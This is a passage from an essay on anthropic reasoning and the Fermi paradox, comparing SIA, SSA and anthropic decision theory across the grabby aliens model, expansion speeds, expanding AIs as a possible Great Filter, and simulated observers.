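Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that humanity could escape by choosing its strategy at random. This would make any particular plan rare, but they recognise a difficulty if all civilisations act randomly. The arithmetic above also applies to the decision to randomise. If half of all civilisations randomise, their average chance of success is still at most two in a million.

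Shulman's reasoning weakens Grace's advice to give possible filters priority over AI. A danger that almost no civilisation escapes must be very hard to escape, while an expanding AI is a threat mainly in worlds with an early filter, where a civilisation's efforts are more likely to make a difference.

In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), Wei Dai gave a reason to work on late filters anyway. He proposed choosing as if you were deciding for every copy of yourself in every possible universe. Spending on late filters is wasted in universes where the filter is early, but universes with late filters contain more copies of you, and a utilitarian can count the benefits to all of them.

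If a million civilisations each build refuges that raise their chance of expanding from one in a million to two in a million, one more civilisation will expand on average. The policy therefore makes sense only if one successful expansion is worth more than the cost of a million sets of refuges.

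## What changes once alien expansion and simulations are counted?

Expanding civilisations take over planets where other civilisations would have arisen, which makes observers in our situation rarer. But they might also run detailed computer simulations of civilisations like ours, which could make such observers far more common. Under SIA, either effect could alter Grace's conclusion.

### Expansion at nearly the speed of light

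Grace assumes that we would notice an expanding AI. In the discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one reader objected that we might get almost no warning if the AI travelled fast enough. At 99.9% of the speed of light, an AI crossing the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its launch. Nearly every young civilisation would then see an empty sky, even if all of them went on to build expanding AIs.

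Carl Shulman replied that this explains why nobody sees the AIs coming, but not why our planet was not already occupied. If such AIs were common, they would have occupied most planets long ago, and nearly all civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier than ours. He added that it makes no difference whether you consider the number of observers who share our evidence, as SIA does, or their share of all observers, as SSA does. The objector conceded that our late arrival was worrying.

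Olson's formulas in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) show how the share of expanding civilisations that would have reached us depends on their speed. If they expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, then of all those that began within our past light cone, a fraction v³ would have reached us by now, and the rest would be visible but still on their way. At half the speed of light, one in eight would have arrived, and at 99.9% nearly all would have. So if expansion is fast, the main evidence against common expansion is that we exist on an untouched planet, and telescope observations add little.

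Olson then applies SIA, with a log-uniform prior for how often expanding civilisations appear, and finds that they are about as common as they can be without having overrun us. If they expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − v³, which is 87.5% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine-tenths. On average, half of the universe is already occupied in this model. So SIA does not make expansions rare in the universe as a whole, even if it makes one *from Earth* unlikely.

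### Grabby civilisations

Hanson, Martin and colleagues built a model of this kind in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) to explain why humanity appeared so early. They call a civilisation grabby if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds and stops others from arising there, and quiet if it doesn't.

Our early arrival is puzzling because of "hard steps", evolutionary steps that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life needs n of them, its chance of finishing in time grows as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most stars will outlast the sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. Grabby civilisations remove the puzzle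 because once they have filled the universe, nobody else can arise in empty space, so civilisations like ours have to be early.

The model has only three parameters.

| Parameter | Evidence used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps (adjusted for large volumes of space) | Timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilisations begin | Humanity's date, treated as a typical starting date | Known to within a factor of about two |
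| Speed of expansion | We see no alien territory in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

The date humanity appeared counts as evidence even if we never become grabby, because a grabby civilisation could have begun then. These estimates imply that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

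An expanding AI counts as grabby whether or not its makers survive. Even vacuum collapse, which Grace had also ruled out as a filter, fits the model if a civilisation sets it off and it spreads at the speed of light.

The model keeps most of Grace's premises. An expanding AI is still not a filter, and none has reached us. Grabby civilisations begin only about once per million galaxies, so civilisations at our stage would have to be about that rare if they usually produced expanding AIs. But the model weakens the inference from seeing no grabby civilisations to there being none. We may see none because most of those near enough to see would have taken our planet before we evolved.

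Hanson and colleagues use R for the number of quiet civilisations per grabby one. A quiet civilisation's chance of turning grabby is 1/R, which corresponds to p_expands in the two-stage filter model. When one of them asked on Twitter about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5. But R would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. It would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active there now, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. Finding alien signals soon would therefore be evidence that humanity has almost no chance of expanding.

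They mention only briefly that SIA favours values of R in proportion to their size. This is Grace's doomsday argument applied to a universe where expansion is common.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion is visible. It argues that existing searches count against civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies, but not against machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues had already noted that if alien territory looks only subtly different, the empty sky no longer shows that expansion is fast, and astronomers might still find faint circular borders.

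Whether SIA counts against a quiet, expanding AI depends on what its machines do to young planets. If they use up every planetary system they reach, our existence is still evidence against their being common. SIA gives no reason to doubt machines that leave inhabited planets alone, because they don't reduce the number of observers like us, but machines that leave so much untouched are hardly the AI explosion that Grace had in mind.

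### What SIA implies about speed

Olson and Ord, whose rule for updating the chance of expansion came up earlier, found that SIA has an even stronger effect on the speed of expansion. A civilisation that spreads in all directions fills a volume proportional to the cube of its speed. Let γ be the rate at which human-stage civilisations appear, q the fraction that expand, and s a constant for the space and time available. The fraction of the universe still unoccupied is then

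e^(−γqv³s)

and the number of civilisations in our position is proportional to γ times this fraction. A log-uniform prior for γ contributes a factor of 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Adding up over all values of γ leaves

1 ÷ (qv³s)

The q gives the rule already mentioned, and the v³ means that SIA also divides the prior probability of each speed v by v³.

In their example, after hearing two equally convincing lectures, you think a top speed of 0.1 times the speed of light is as likely as 0.9. The faster speed is nine times the slower one, and nine cubed is 729, so the slow universe has room for 729 times as many civilisations like ours. After applying SIA, you should be 99.9% sure that the slower speed is the right one.

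Olson and Ord treat this as a test of SIA. They predict that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to another star at a fifth of the speed of light, will run into unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds turn out to be practical, that would discredit both the low-speed prediction and the prediction of increased existential risk, since they follow from the same reasoning.

The test is weaker than it sounds, because searching the sky changes the prediction. In a slow universe full of civilisations, many of the expanding ones should be visible. If a search that could not have missed any of them finds none, the estimate of speed returns to 50/50. If the search had only a 50% chance of detecting each one, finding none would lower the probability of the slow case from 99.9% to about 63%. Even with a 1% chance, it would fall to 98.5%. Olson and Ord leave open how many expanding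 civilisations existing observations should have revealed, so it is unclear how surprised a believer in SIA should be by a fast spacecraft.

If a search finds no expanding civilisations, the estimate of q still does not return to its original value. The search constrains only the estimated number of expanding civilisations, which depends on γ multiplied by q, and SIA still gives more weight to the possibility that this number comes from many civilisations that rarely expand.

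### Deciding for every copy

Some people working on these problems would rather not assign anthropic probabilities at all. Under Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), as under Wei Dai's proposal for late filters, you keep your prior probabilities and choose for all your copies at once. Worlds with more copies then matter more to your decision, as under SIA, but so do worlds where each copy can achieve more.

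For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing, this can cancel Grace's doomsday shift. In the earlier two-world example, World A has one civilisation that is certain to expand, and World B has a million that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose you can make an expansion go well if it happens, for example by making AI friendly. Your choice affects one expansion on average in either world. The two worlds should therefore count in your decision in proportion to their prior probabilities, 99 to 1, even though SIA implies that you almost certainly live in World B.

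In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) uses this reasoning to set the doomsday shift aside and asks how much space would be left for us. In simulations where probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, other civilisations reach an average of 95% of the accessible universe before we do. If we never left home, they would eventually take about 64% of the remaining 5%, and the other 36% would stay empty.

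If alien civilisations are as valuable as ours, preventing human extinction is worth only 36% of what it would be worth if they had no value, because aliens would colonise most of the space that humans would have used. Improving how Earth's descendants use their space keeps its full value. Finnveden counts AI alignment as this kind of improvement, since an unaligned AI would probably colonise space too.

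SIA and ADT can still give different answers. A commenter on Finnveden's post compared two theories. In the first, Earth is certain to have life and no other planet has any. In the second, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because that theory makes life on Earth twice as likely. A total utilitarian using ADT would give the second far more weight if the inhabitants of other planets reason much as we do, since their choices would be linked to ours.

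In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook compares all these approaches in one model with eight uncertain quantities. The table gives the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe, under three priors for the number of hard steps life needs. For the two versions of ADT, the figure is instead the weight to give that possibility when making decisions.

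| Approach | Few hard steps | Middle prior | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only observers in civilisations that are not grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The result in the second row contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who, Cook argues, implicitly used the same version of SSA. Cook's model has a simpler explanation for why we appeared so early: planets around long-lived stars are not habitable. We would then be fairly typical even if there were no grabby aliens. If you are certain that those planets can support advanced life, this explanation fails and grabby civilisations become likely again.

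Cook also describes the single simulated world that best fits our evidence under SIA. In that world, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, but only 2.5% of civilisations like ours become grabby. Cook calls this the SIA doomsday argument in action. The 2.5% is not reassuring, because Cook's prior excludes figures below 1%, and SIA would favour much smaller ones if the prior allowed them.

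For a total utilitarian using ADT, the world that matters most is quite different. In Cook's example, about 90% of civilisations become grabby and only 150 or so appear per observable universe, so each can claim far more space. A total utilitarian should give more weight to worlds without rivals if grabby civilisations are likely to fight over everything within reach, while an average utilitarian should give more weight to worlds with many rivals if they can trade on very good terms.

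### Observers inside simulations

All the models so far assume that observers like us arise only on natural planets. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* drops this assumption. Mark Xu based the post on interviews with Shulman, and notes that Shulman and Bostrom made a similar argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

It builds on Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost never reach technological maturity, mature civilisations almost never simulate their ancestors or similar beings, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. If either of the first two is true, few or no simulated observers are in our position, so SIA strongly favours the third.

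Bostrom estimated that computers using the resources of our local supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10^29 human lives per second. Cook points out that one part in 10^17 of that power could simulate a trillion lives in one second, about ten times the number of people who have ever lived.

Simulations undo the shift in the two-world example. Suppose each expansion leads to a trillion simulated civilisations like ours. Worlds A and B each contain one expansion, and so a trillion simulated civilisations. The extra million natural ones in World B barely change its total, so the odds stay at about 99 to 1 in favour of World A. SIA would favour either world by a factor of a million over a third world with a million natural civilisations and no expansion.

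In Xu's example, expansion produces a trillion times as many observers like us as a galaxy full of doomed civilisations would, so SIA favours expansion by a trillion to one. Even if you thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that simulations are possible and simulated people would be conscious, SIA would still favour expansion by about a million to one.

Xu concludes that SIA favours enough expansion to put most of the universe's resources to use, but beyond that gives no strong reason to expect or rule out late filters. An expanding AI could run these simulations as well as a human civilisation could, so SIA might even raise the probability that such AIs exist somewhere. Friendly and unfriendly expansion would also no longer be equivalent under SIA. If one kind of AI ran far more simulations of worlds like ours, SIA would favour worlds where that kind was common.

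### What simulations leave standing

Readers of Xu's post replied that the doomsday argument still holds if you ask what will happen to *us*. If we are not in a simulation, SIA compares only natural civilisations and still makes World B more probable. If we are in a simulation, we probably won't expand either. Simulating a civilisation that fills galaxies takes far more resources than simulating one on a single planet, so most simulations would probably stop before that point.

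Either way, we should not expect an AI from Earth to remake the universe. This conclusion does not extend to an AI disaster confined to a simulated Earth. Simulators might be especially interested in such a disaster, since Cook suggests that grabby civilisations could simulate others to learn about the values and behaviour of those they may meet.

Xu also notes that Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, which some people use to reach SIA's conclusions, needs a world in which nobody else has exactly your memories, yet ends up predicting a world with vast numbers of duplicates. Xu does not endorse SIA for making decisions and prefers an approach closer to Armstrong's.

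On that approach, it can make sense to act as if you are not in a simulation even if you almost certainly are. Suppose a trillion simulations contain ten billion people each, and all your copies make the same choice. The choice could affect about 10^22 simulated lives. But one copy lives in the original civilisation, and if that civilisation's descendants take over a supercluster, Bostrom's figure gives about 3 × 10^38 lives in the first century alone. That copy could affect more than 10^16 times as many lives as all the simulated copies together.

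This assumes that what we do now will still matter when the expansion begins. Cook expects that it could, because an advanced AI's values might become locked in. If the effects of our choices fade before then, the original copy loses its special importance, and improving the lives of people alive today becomes a better use of effort.
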